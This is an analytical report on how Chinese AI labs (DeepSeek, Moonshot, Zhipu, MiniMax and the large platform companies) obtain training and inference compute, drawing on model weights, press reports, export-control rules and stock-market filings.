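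DeepSeek probably generated the starting values on the machines that ran the training, as labs usually do. Generating them takes only a moment, so it could have used one rented B300 and trained the model on other chips. But if DeepSeek had started both models on a single convenient machine, the two would probably show the same layout. Instead, V4-Flash matches a B200 or B300, which usually come in servers with eight GPUs, and V4-Pro matches chips that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek had access to at least two different Blackwell systems.

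The location of these systems is much less certain. DeepSeek could have smuggled them into China or rented them abroad, and only the official's statement puts them in Inner Mongolia. The New York Times traced 28 Blackwell servers through Chinese filings. At eight GPUs each, they would hold 224 chips, about a tenth of the number Unemployment Labs estimates for V4-Pro. The filings do not show that DeepSeek used these servers.

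DeepSeek likely used Blackwells for V4, though this is more certain for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro. Ascend chips may have contributed, but only Huawei has said they did. No public record shows how many of either chip DeepSeek used.

### The data centre in Ulanqab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The region is a hub of the state-coordinated computing network. According to people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, which TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) also reports. Part of the site should start operating in late 2027 or early 2028. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither company had confirmed the plan. It is unclear whether this is the data centre that the American official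 mentioned in February.

The chips would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the computing speed of the Hopper fleet that SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025. Their combined memory speed would be about 640 million GB/s, compared with 188 million for that fleet. High memory speed suits inference, which is DeepSeek's intended use for the chips. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the company does not currently plan to train models on them, although Huawei also designed the 950DT for training.

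The 2025 reports described the same division of labour, with Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. The new Huawei chips are fast enough for training. At 35% of its peak speed, a 950DT would perform about 1.75 × 10^14 operations a second, so pre-training V4-Pro would take about 15 million chip-hours, or about four days on all 160,000 chips if they could work together on one run. CBINEWS reports that Huawei's Atlas 950 system can link up to 8,192 Ascend chips, and a single full-size system would need about 78 days. DeepSeek's reluctance to train on them is therefore more likely due to software, reliability or its experience in 2025 than to computing speed, though nobody from the company has explained it.

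The 160,000 chips are only part of the plan. Outlook Business reports that DeepSeek's computing infrastructure in the region should reach the scale of a gigawatt. The chips would draw 240 megawatts if each 950DT needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. That assumption is roughly in line with Huawei's earlier systems. About three-quarters of a gigawatt would be left for other equipment, which no report describes. For comparison, all of Fire-Flyer 2 drew about 3 megawatts.

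Huawei's output is the main constraint. Shortages of advanced memory and other parts could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to Outlook Business, and other customers want the chips too. If Huawei made 300,000, DeepSeek's order would take more than half of them. Bloomberg's sources expected delivery to take more than a year. Huawei had said the chip would come out in the last quarter of 2026, so DeepSeek could not have used it to train the V4 models it released in April.

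CBINEWS reports that DeepSeek expects to cut the price of V4-Pro substantially once Huawei ships its Ascend 950 systems in large numbers. A price cut would show that DeepSeek has more capacity for inference, but not which chips it will use to train its next model.

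## Where does Moonshot get the compute for its Kimi models?

Moonshot AI appears to rent most of the chips it uses, whereas DeepSeek started with a cluster that its parent company had bought. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on Nvidia H800s. Accounts differ on how it trained Kimi K3, the much larger model it launched in July 2026. Bloomberg reported about 20,000 Hopper chips obtained through a computing deal with Alibaba. The Information reported Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and a White House official said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand. These accounts are largely compatible, and the best evidence suggests that Moonshot used Blackwells for at least part of the training, though how many it used is much less certain.

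Renting makes a lab's computing power harder to trace, because the purchase records belong to the suppliers and the lab can use several suppliers at once or switch between them.

### What Moonshot has disclosed

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a cluster of servers with eight H800s and eight 400-gigabit network adapters each, much like the one DeepSeek used for V3. The report's infrastructure section does not give the number of GPUs, the GPU-hours, the cluster's owner or its location.

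The size of the run is easier to work out. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula used earlier for DeepSeek's models gives:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot's pre-training run needed about 10% less computation than DeepSeek's run for V3. If Moonshot's GPUs worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's, pre-training took about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or seven weeks on 2,048 H800s. It may have taken longer, because Moonshot did not use the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for most of V3's training.

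Moonshot's engineers write that training "often progresses under dynamic resource availability", so they designed K2's training to run on any number of servers that is a multiple of 32. Each group of 32 servers has 256 GPUs and holds one complete copy of the model. The software divides the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages, then spreads the 384 experts in each layer over 16 GPUs, with 24 experts per GPU. The parameters and gradients take up about 6 terabytes, or 24 of the 80 GB on each GPU. Intermediate results fill most of the rest, and the software moves the overflow to the server's ordinary memory. To train faster, Moonshot can add another group of 256 GPUs with its own copy of the model, without changing the layout.

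This design suits a company that rents, because the company can add servers whenever a supplier has some free. But the engineers give another reason for it, which is that the same setup works for small experiments and large runs. A lab that owned its cluster would want that too, so the design is only weak evidence that Moonshot rented the H800s. If Moonshot did rent them from a Chinese cloud company that bought them before the American ban of October 2023, the arrangement was probably legal.

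According to the abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and its training recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. The abstract does not name any chips.

Some of the code Moonshot published with K3 offers clues about the hardware. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the blogger codepointer notes that the fast version of the model's new attention method needs a Hopper chip or newer. That rules out A100s but not H800s or Blackwells. Moonshot did not publish the backward pass, the part of this code needed only for training.

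Another Moonshot program, MoonEP, gives every GPU the same number of tokens to process by copying busy experts to less busy GPUs over NVLink. NVLink connects only eight GPUs in an H800 server but 72 in a GB300 rack, so a rack would let the program balance work across more GPUs. Moonshot might have wanted GB300s for this reason, but that doesn't show it had them.

K3's post-training was easier to spread over different sites. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then taught a single model to imitate all nine. The nine versions didn't need to exchange data while they trained, so a lab could in principle have trained them on separate rented clusters. According to codepointer, an experiment with texts of up to a million tokens fitted on a few hundred GPUs.

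### Four accounts of K3's chips

The accounts differ in the type of chip, the supplier and the kind of evidence behind them.

| Account | Chips | Supplier or place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | About 20,000 Hopper chips | Computing deal with Alibaba | Press report |
| The Information | Nvidia chips, including Blackwells | At least two Chinese cloud providers | People familiar with the matter |
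| Michael Kratsios, White House | GB300s; no number | Some bought, others used in Thailand | Statement by a named official, without published evidence |
| Unemployment Labs | 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells (best estimate) | Not identified | Traces in the published weights and a calculation of the run's size |

Kratsios made his allegation on X about a week after K3 came out. He didn't say when Moonshot got the chips or how many there were, and he said only that Moonshot "likely" used them in training. He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to Stan.

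The Information published its report the following week. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two cloud providers because none had enough Blackwells on its own, and its engineers improved the network between the data centres. This account is more specific than Kratsios's about how the training worked, though readers can't check its sources. It doesn't mention Moonshot buying any servers itself. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes the arrangement as getting around both American export controls and Chinese import controls.

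The Bloomberg account differs most from the others because it involves older chips. Alibaba could have lawfully bought H800s or H20s when Nvidia was allowed to sell them in China, and then rented them to Moonshot there. Buying Blackwells for use in China would have legally required an American licence.

### Could 20,000 Hopper chips have trained K3?

They could have, depending on the type of Hopper chip. The number of training tokens is unknown, so the table uses K2's 15.5 trillion as a low case and DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion as a high one. It assumes that every chip runs at 35% of its peak speed and that all the chips can work together on one run.

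| | 15.5 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP for pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Days on 20,000 H800s, H100s or H200s | 16 | 34 |
| Days on 20,000 H20s | 107 | 227 |
| B300s needed to finish in 90 days | 1,400 | 3,000 |

With 20,000 full-speed Hopper chips in one cluster, Moonshot could have finished pre-training in about a month at most, and would have had little reason to collect Blackwells from several suppliers. One explanation is that many of the 20,000 were the much slower H20s. Asianet Newsable, also citing The Information, reports that Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to run K3 for its users. Another explanation is that the chips were in several places or already in use for other work. The two press reports would then describe different parts of the same fleet, with Blackwells used for pre-training and Hopper chips for inference, experiments and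 perhaps post-training.

Alibaba could also be one of the cloud providers in The Information's account, since that account covers Nvidia chips in general and not just Blackwells. The accounts conflict only if Bloomberg meant that Moonshot trained K3 entirely on Hopper chips. That seems unlikely, because Unemployment Labs found that a Blackwell had generated the starting values of K3's weights. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on other chips, but a company with 20,000 Hopper chips is unlikely to have borrowed a Blackwell just to generate starting values.

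The two pieces of evidence for Blackwells are fairly independent. Unemployment Labs worked from the published weights, which don't depend on what anyone told The Information. Kratsios's statement is less clearly independent of the press reports, because officials and journalists often talk to the same people in the industry, and The Information published after he did.

### Training across two data centres

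The Information's claim that Moonshot joined separate data centres could be true if each full copy of the model stayed inside one of them, as K2's groups of 256 GPUs would allow. Chips in different places can't easily train one model together, but the difficulty depends on which data has to travel between them. When a model sends tokens to experts on other GPUs, the traffic is heavy and the GPUs need the answers within a fraction of a second, so this exchange has to stay within one data centre.

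Two copies of the model only need to exchange gradients, once per training step. For K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that means about 5.6 terabytes in each direction. Assuming a step takes 30 seconds, the sites need a connection of about 1.5 terabits a second to finish the exchange within one step. Four 400-gigabit links would be enough, half as many as each K2 server had. Cloud companies can run that much capacity over fibre between data centres in the same region, so the claim is technically plausible. The engineers would still have to keep the exchange from delaying the next step, which may be the network improvement The Information described.

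More simply, Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 at one site and used the other for reinforcement learning, and would then only have needed to copy the weights between them from time to time. Either arrangement counts as training K3 on capacity from two providers.

The GB300s in Thailand are unlikely to have been part of a pre-training run in China, because they would have needed the same connection of more than a terabit a second, but over international cables. If Moonshot used them for training, it probably either ran a separate job on them, such as experiments or post-training, or did the entire pre-training run in Thailand. Pre-training in Thailand would contradict The Information's reporting, unless Moonshot's cloud providers were Chinese companies with data centres abroad. Kratsios treated the use of the Thai chips as a breach of export rules, but the law on renting chips abroad was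 in dispute before the new American rule of November 2026.

The evidence that Moonshot used Blackwells in Thailand is weaker than the evidence that it used Blackwells at all. Only Kratsios has said the chips were in Thailand, and the traces in K3's weights can't show where a chip was. He is also the only source for the claim that Moonshot acquired servers, and the weights can't confirm that either. "Acquired" could mean that Moonshot bought the servers or that a supplier installed them for its use.

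### The 32 servers in Qingyang

On 10 November 2026, Bloomberg reported on financing records that are the only public documents linking Moonshot to particular Blackwell servers. The records show August contracts for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). The servers are in Qingyang, a city in western China and a hub of the state-coordinated computing network. The Standard describes the documents as filings with regulators in Beijing.

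The owner of the servers is Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that sells DJI drones, according to its own website. It borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy them and pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the Chinese spirit Maotai, and had recently moved into AI. How that company got the servers is unknown, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm that anyone had an American export licence for them. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers, and Super Micro said it does no business with them.

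The contracts are worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or 13.5 million yuan per server and about $253,000 per GPU. Bloomberg estimates that this price is about 350% above the going rate in the United States. If the contracts run for three years, Moonshot would pay about $9.60 per GPU-hour, nearly five times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800. The loan alone averages about $940,000 per server. Prices this high would be expected for goods that can't be bought legally.

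Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

The name may have been removed to correct a false entry or to hide a true one. The documents don't prove that Moonshot agreed to the deal, because a borrower could gain from showing a bank a large contract with a famous customer. But the bank had accepted the contract as security, so it had a strong reason to check it. Moonshot's denial covers its dealings with the owner, which might be literally true if it rented the servers through an intermediary, although the contract in the records is with Moonshot itself. Moonshot also has a reason to avoid any link to banned chips, because it hopes to sell shares to the public. The documents are more likely genuine than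 not.

Even if they are genuine, they show very little about scale. At eight GPUs per server, 32 servers hold 256 GPUs. That is about 1% of the 20,000 chips in the reported Alibaba deal, or about 3% by computing speed if the Alibaba chips are as fast as H100s. It is about a tenth of the Blackwells that Unemployment Labs estimates for K3. Pre-training K3 on these servers would have taken between 16 months and almost three years.

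The dates don't fit either, since Moonshot launched K3 in July and the contracts are from August. The servers could have been for K3's users, for experiments or for the next model. Thirty-two servers is also the smallest group that could train K2, though cloud companies often sell capacity in such round lots.

The documents also don't confirm what Kratsios said. He described GB300s and said some of the chips were in Thailand, whereas the Qingyang servers contain B300s. But the documents describe a separate case that makes it more believable that Chinese labs can rent Blackwells inside China.

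### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot ran short of capacity within days of launching K3. On 19 July 2026 it paused new subscriptions and wrote on X that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity, adding "Our GPUs are feeling it". *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that existing subscribers kept their access and that Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. It also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The shortage was probably real and not just a way to advertise K3's popularity, because turning away paying customers is expensive.

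This was a shortage of chips for inference. K3 has to be loaded into memory before it can answer a question, and its parameters take up 5.6 terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. 64 H20s have a combined memory of about 6.1 terabytes, which is why Moonshot reportedly recommends that customers who run K3 themselves connect at least 64 chips. The chips in Qingyang would be enough for four groups of 64.

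Moonshot could not easily fill the gap by buying more chips in China. The Information reported that Beijing discourages companies from using H20s and wants them to choose Chinese chips. But a model like K3 needs large servers, and those with Chinese chips were scarce, with customers waiting up to six months for them. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* describes Moonshot's search for chips as part of a shortage across China's technology sector.

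CNBC reported that by November Moonshot was in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe, mainly for inference. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes the plan as remote access through neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. At 64 chips for each copy of K3, a cluster of 8,000 could run 125 copies.

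Hess wrote on 6 November, 13 days before the new American rule on rented computing took effect. The rule's threshold is 750 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 8,000 H100s would be more than 10 times that, and one of 8,000 B300s more than 25 times. A European supplier would therefore need a licence to give Moonshot a cluster that large. The reports describe negotiations, not a signed lease.

Moonshot is planning a much larger model, Kimi K4, and seeking more Blackwells for it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. If K4 had twice as many active parameters as K3 and trained on the same amount of text, pre-training it in 90 days would take between 2,800 and 6,000 B300s. That is not a large number by American standards, but if The Information is right, no single Chinese provider had enough Blackwells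 even for K3.

Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, which may produce better evidence. It would have to describe its spending in a prospectus, and Hong Kong prospectuses usually show how much a company pays its five largest suppliers, though often without naming them. Moonshot would also take a bigger risk by repeating its denial about Qingyang in a prospectus than in a reply to a reporter. Its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax have already had to publish prospectuses.

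## What do the stock-market filings of Zhipu and MiniMax show?

Zhipu and MiniMax rent nearly all of their computing power. In the first half of 2026, each spent at least $230 million to $250 million on research costs other than pay, probably most of it on computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent 26,000 to 28,000 H800s around the clock for those six months. These are calculations from the companies' accounts, because neither reports the number or type of accelerators it trains on.

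Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, its formal name at the time (now Z.AI Co., Ltd.). A company that lists there must publish several years of audited accounts and then report twice a year. Outside accountants only review the half-year figures, which is a lighter check than an audit. Neither an audit nor a review covers what managers write about their technology.

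### How much goes on computing?

MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025, about a third more than in 2024, largely because of cloud computing for training, according to BriefGlance's *MiniMax*. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan (about $440 million), up 45%, which it attributes to a larger research team and higher fees to outside computing suppliers.

The companies' losses are a poor guide to their computing costs. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an adjusted loss of $251 million. The adjustments mainly remove changes in the value of financial liabilities, which cost the company no cash.

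The half-year accounts allow a better estimate. They don't separate computing from other research costs, but they give the total pay of all employees. Subtracting that total from research spending gives a minimum for research costs other than pay. The table uses Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same title (2026).

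| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1,595m yuan | 2,131m yuan | $124m | $297m |
| Pay of all employees | 500m yuan | 482m yuan | $36m | $69m |
| Research spending minus all pay | 1,095m yuan (69%) | 1,649m yuan (77%) | $88m (71%) | $228m (77%) |
| Cost of sales | 95m yuan | 702m yuan | $27m | $96m |

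Some of the remainder must have gone on data, software and other items. But some of the pay went to sales and office staff, so research costs other than pay were higher than the table shows. The two errors partly cancel out.

Zhipu's results also provide a check on this estimate. Zhipu reports a "compute multiplier", its cloud revenue divided by its spending on computing for training and inference, and says it rose about 14-fold in a year. Cloud revenue rose 28-fold over the same period, from 29 million to 825 million yuan, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled. Adding the cost of sales, which is mainly computing for users, to the remainders in the table also shows spending roughly doubling, from 1.19 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to 2.35 billion ($350 million) in the first half of 2026.

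### Who owns the machines?

At the end of 2025, all of MiniMax's property and equipment, including its office furniture, had a book value of $1.6 million. At $27,000 per GPU, the average implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, that amount would buy fewer than 60 GPUs. MiniMax therefore trained its models on other companies' machines.

One of those companies was Alibaba. iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* reports from the prospectus that MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. At the rate in the table, MiniMax would have spent about three times that on computing in nine months, so it probably had other large suppliers. Alibaba also owns 13.7% of MiniMax, has an executive on MiniMax's board, and competes with it through the Qwen models. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI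 Firm to Go Public* adds that Tencent, another cloud company with its own models, owns 2.6%.

MiniMax may have started buying servers in 2026. Its property and equipment grew to $74.9 million by June, but MiniMax doesn't explain the increase, which could also have come from a building. If the increase was all servers, it would have paid for about 1,100 GPUs at the Blackwell price of $70,000 that Unemployment Labs assumed, or 2,800 at $27,000.

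Zhipu used to lease computing equipment, which accounting rules treat much like a purchase. In 2025 it switched mainly to buying computing as a service, and its capital expenditure fell by 83.8% to 74.7 million yuan, according to Quartr's *H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). For these services, Zhipu's accounts show the expense but not the equipment used. In June 2026 Zhipu owed 1.43 billion yuan for computing services, almost twice as much as six months earlier. It had also paid 1.24 billion yuan in advance for computing services and other items, more than ten times as much as before. Suppliers can ask for advance payment when capacity is scarce, but Zhipu doesn't name its suppliers or describe the contracts.

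### How many GPUs would that rent?

Renting one GPU at $2 an hour for all 4,344 hours of the first half of 2026 would have cost $8,688. Dividing the remainders in the table by this cost gives the average number of GPUs each company could have rented for research. DeepSeek used the same price for its H800s, and MiniMax's figures for its M1 model imply almost the same. The table also shows a lower and a higher price.

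| Price per GPU-hour | Zhipu ($245 million) | MiniMax ($228 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 56,000 | 52,000 |
| $2 | 28,000 | 26,000 |
| $4 | 14,000 | 13,000 |

If the whole research budget had gone on computing, these numbers would be about 30% higher. If the labs had rented Blackwells at the $9.60 an hour implied by the Qingyang documents, they could have afforded only 5,900 and 5,500, though each lab's chips would still have matched the computing speed of about 14,000 H100s.

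For all of 2025, the same method gives about 14,000 H800s for Zhipu at $2 an hour, or 25,000 if all its research spending went on computing. The lower figure is probably too low, because the pay subtracted that year included large share awards, some to staff outside research.

Any single training run must have been far smaller than these totals allow, because the same budget also paid for experiments, post-training and other models, including image or video models. The budget limits total GPU-hours but not the number of chips in use at one time, since a lab can rent more chips for a few weeks and fewer afterwards.

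Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model it released in August 2026, show how large the difference can be. The model has 18 billion active parameters, and Zhipu describes a "30T-scale" body of training data. If that means 30 trillion tokens, the formula used for DeepSeek's models gives:

6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about the same as for DeepSeek-V3. At V3's efficiency, pre-training would take 2.6 million H800-hours and cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour, or about 2% of Zhipu's estimated research computing for six months. Even a run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would use only about 6% of it.

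Zhipu also says it currently puts post-training first. Its strongest model, GLM-5.3, has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu spent a month training it further with reinforcement learning. A rising computing budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean larger pre-training runs.

### What did the Entity List change for Zhipu?

BIS added Zhipu and ten other Chinese organisations to its Entity List on 16 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. The list is for organisations that BIS has reasonable cause to believe act against American national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to export anything covered by American export law to Zhipu, not just advanced chips. Zhipu therefore lost access to new H20s three months before other Chinese companies did.

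The listing restricts new exports to Zhipu, but a Chinese cloud company that had already bought H800s lawfully could keep renting them to Zhipu. Zhipu switched from leasing equipment to buying services in the same year as the listing, but it attributes the switch to fast-growing demand and a desire for more flexibility.

Zhipu's spending gives no sign that the US Entity List cut off its access to computing. Its research spending rose 45% in 2025, its first year on the list, and was 34% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Part of the increase could be higher prices, and the accounts don't show which chips the money paid for. Zhipu may have ended up with older or Chinese chips that it would not otherwise have chosen.

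Neither company's half-year results discuss American export controls directly, and MiniMax's don't mention them at all. Zhipu lists its dependence on third parties for computing among its principal risks, since an interruption or a change in price could hurt the business, and refers readers to its prospectus for further risks.

Both announcements date from August 2026, before BIS issued its rule on rented computing in November. Renting 750 H100s, the rule's threshold, for six months at $2 an hour each costs about $6.5 million, less than 3% of either company's estimated spending on research computing. The accounts don't show where the rented machines are, but if either lab rents a significant share of its capacity abroad, its suppliers there will probably need licences.

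### The cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips

Zhipu reports that it runs its models for users on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, 10 times the number of GPUs in Fire-Flyer 2. It doesn't name the manufacturer, so the cluster's computing speed is unknown. If the chips were all Ascend 910Cs, they would be about as fast as 80,000 H100s. Zhipu also doesn't say where the cluster is or whether all the chips are on one site.

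Zhipu is very unlikely to own the 100,000 chips. Its property and equipment were worth 855 million yuan in June 2026, of which 360 million came from Beijing Hongzuan, a company it had bought in May. Zhipu doesn't describe that company's property, which might be an office or a data centre. The remaining 495 million yuan is less than 5,000 yuan ($740) per chip, whereas High-Flyer paid about 100,000 yuan for each A100 with its server and network. Zhipu must be renting most of the chips from a supplier it doesn't name.

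If Zhipu had spent its entire cost of sales for the half-year on renting 100,000 chips, it would have paid about $0.24 per chip-hour, an eighth of the assumed price of an H800. The chips could be slow, or the supplier could have given an unusually large discount. More likely, the full cluster wasn't in use for the whole six months. Zhipu writes that GLM-5.3-Flash, which came out in August, was the first model for which it fully deployed a cluster of Chinese chips to serve very heavy traffic.

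Zhipu's engineers found that the chips' main weakness was the size and speed of their memory, especially for texts of up to a million tokens. They rewrote the software to do extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, and to send more data between chips to reduce memory use. They also assigned processing images, reading the user's text and writing the answer to separate groups of chips. Zhipu says this tripled the speed of the service on the same hardware and made the cost per token in coding tasks comparable to that of mainstream imported GPUs. Nobody outside the company has published a test of either claim.

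Zhipu describes the cluster only as capacity for inference. Its results don't name the chips that train GLM models, although it has elsewhere claimed to use Ascend for some training. Running inference on Chinese chips frees other chips for training only if Zhipu can use those chips to train.

### Does the state supply Zhipu's computing?

Of these labs, Zhipu is the most likely to combine private training with state-supported computing. Investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in March 2025, two months after it was added to the Entity List. A city that owns shares in a lab has a reason to offer it cheap computing, and many Chinese cities have data centres with spare capacity. But the investments don't show that any of the three cities provided Zhipu with computing.

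Zhipu's accounts suggest that it did not receive large cash subsidies. Companies often record government grants under "other income", and Zhipu's totaled 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, less than 2% of its estimated computing costs. Zhipu attributes the growth in that income mainly to interest on its bank deposits. It also reported 173 million yuan of deferred income, which can include grants received but not yet counted as income. Even if all of this was grants for computing, it would cover about two weeks of Zhipu's estimated computing costs.

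Discounted computing would be harder to detect. If a city-owned data centre charged Zhipu half the market price, the accounts would show only a smaller bill. Accounting rules also allow a company to subtract a grant from the cost it covers, so the grant never appears as income. To rule out such support, Zhipu would have to publish its suppliers' names and prices. Even if there were such support, whether it amounted to state coordination would depend on who decides how the machines are used.

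Money from investors could pay for far more computing than the grants in these accounts. Zhipu raised about HK$5 billion when it listed, and planned to spend about 70% of it on developing models between 2026 and 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). At its 2026 rate of research spending, that 70% would last less than nine months. In July 2026, it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), enough to pay for more than five years of computing at its rate in the first half of 2026.

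## What do the large platform companies hold at home and rent abroad?

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have far more computing power than the specialist labs, but no public source gives a reliable count of any one company's chips. Estimates are based on chip orders, capital spending and the electricity supply of data centres. ByteDance and Tencent probably have more than 200,000 accelerators each, many of them slow H20s. For faster chips, Chinese platform companies have turned to data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, where a non-Chinese operator owns the machines. The American rule of November 2026 has put that supply in doubt.

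### Developers that are also landlords

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all train their own models and sell computing to other firms through cloud divisions. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, develops the Ernie models. Alibaba's cloud division supplies MiniMax and, reportedly, Moonshot. There is less evidence about which labs rent from the other three.

The large platform companies spend far more than the labs that rent computing from them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made $20 billion of capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That is about 160 times what Zhipu spends on research computing in an average quarter, by the estimate from its accounts. All three companies had negative free cash flow, which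 means they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Some of the capital expenditure goes on buildings and ordinary servers, so the total can't be converted directly into a number of accelerators.

ByteDance spends more than any of them, but it is a private company and publishes no such accounts. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 data centres run by over 60 operators, identified tenants where they could, and concluded that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. The landlords mostly provide space, power and cooling, and their tenants normally install their own servers, so this doesn't mean that ByteDance rents its chips.

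If ByteDance has a fifth of the 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in China, its share would be nearly 5 gigawatts. That would power 3.4 million H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the whole country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad. Most of ByteDance's space must therefore hold something else, such as the ordinary servers that store and deliver its videos. Data-centre capacity is a poor measure of a company's AI fleet unless we know what the buildings contain.

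### Purchases and clusters

ByteDance has published the fullest account of a large training cluster. *MegaScale*, a 2024 paper by engineers from ByteDance and Peking University, describes training on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs of the A100's generation. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, the GPUs did useful work at 55.2% of their peak speed, and training ran 1.34 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software. A run for one of ByteDance's production models lasted several weeks and restarted more than 100 times after faults.

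At the test's speed, the cluster could have done the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about 18 days, though a real mixture-of-experts run would have taken longer. The engineers also wrote that ByteDance was building clusters of Hopper chips by September 2023, when Nvidia could still legally sell it H800s for a few more weeks.

The best-known estimate of yearly purchases, by the technology research firm Omdia, is that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. The Financial Times published it that December. Omdia works from companies' reported capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers. If all the chips were H20s, each company's order would equal about 35,000 H100s in computing speed. The figure would be higher if the orders included faster chips, but the published total isn't broken down by model.

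More recent numbers are firmer but much smaller. In January 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to James. The first deliveries to the mainland, in August, were about 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent, together about 5% of the approved total. China's central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November.

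Even 10,000 H200s would make a serious training cluster. If ByteDance or Tencent put all of them on one network, the cluster could pre-train a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro in about a month at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3. Neither company has said whether it has done this.

| Company | Chips ordered or received | Largest cluster on record |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024 (Omdia); about 10,000 H200s received in 2026 (James) | 12,288 GPUs, in *MegaScale* |
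| Tencent | About 230,000 ordered in 2024 (Omdia); about 10,000 H200s received in 2026 (James) | Network advertised in 2024 as able to link 100,000 GPUs; size of any one cluster unknown |
| Alibaba | A share of the approval for more than 400,000 H200s (James) | Network block for about 15,000 GPUs, described by its engineers in 2024 |
| Baidu | Capital spending only, combined with Alibaba's and Tencent's (Everlyn and colleagues) | 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips, announced by the company in 2025 |

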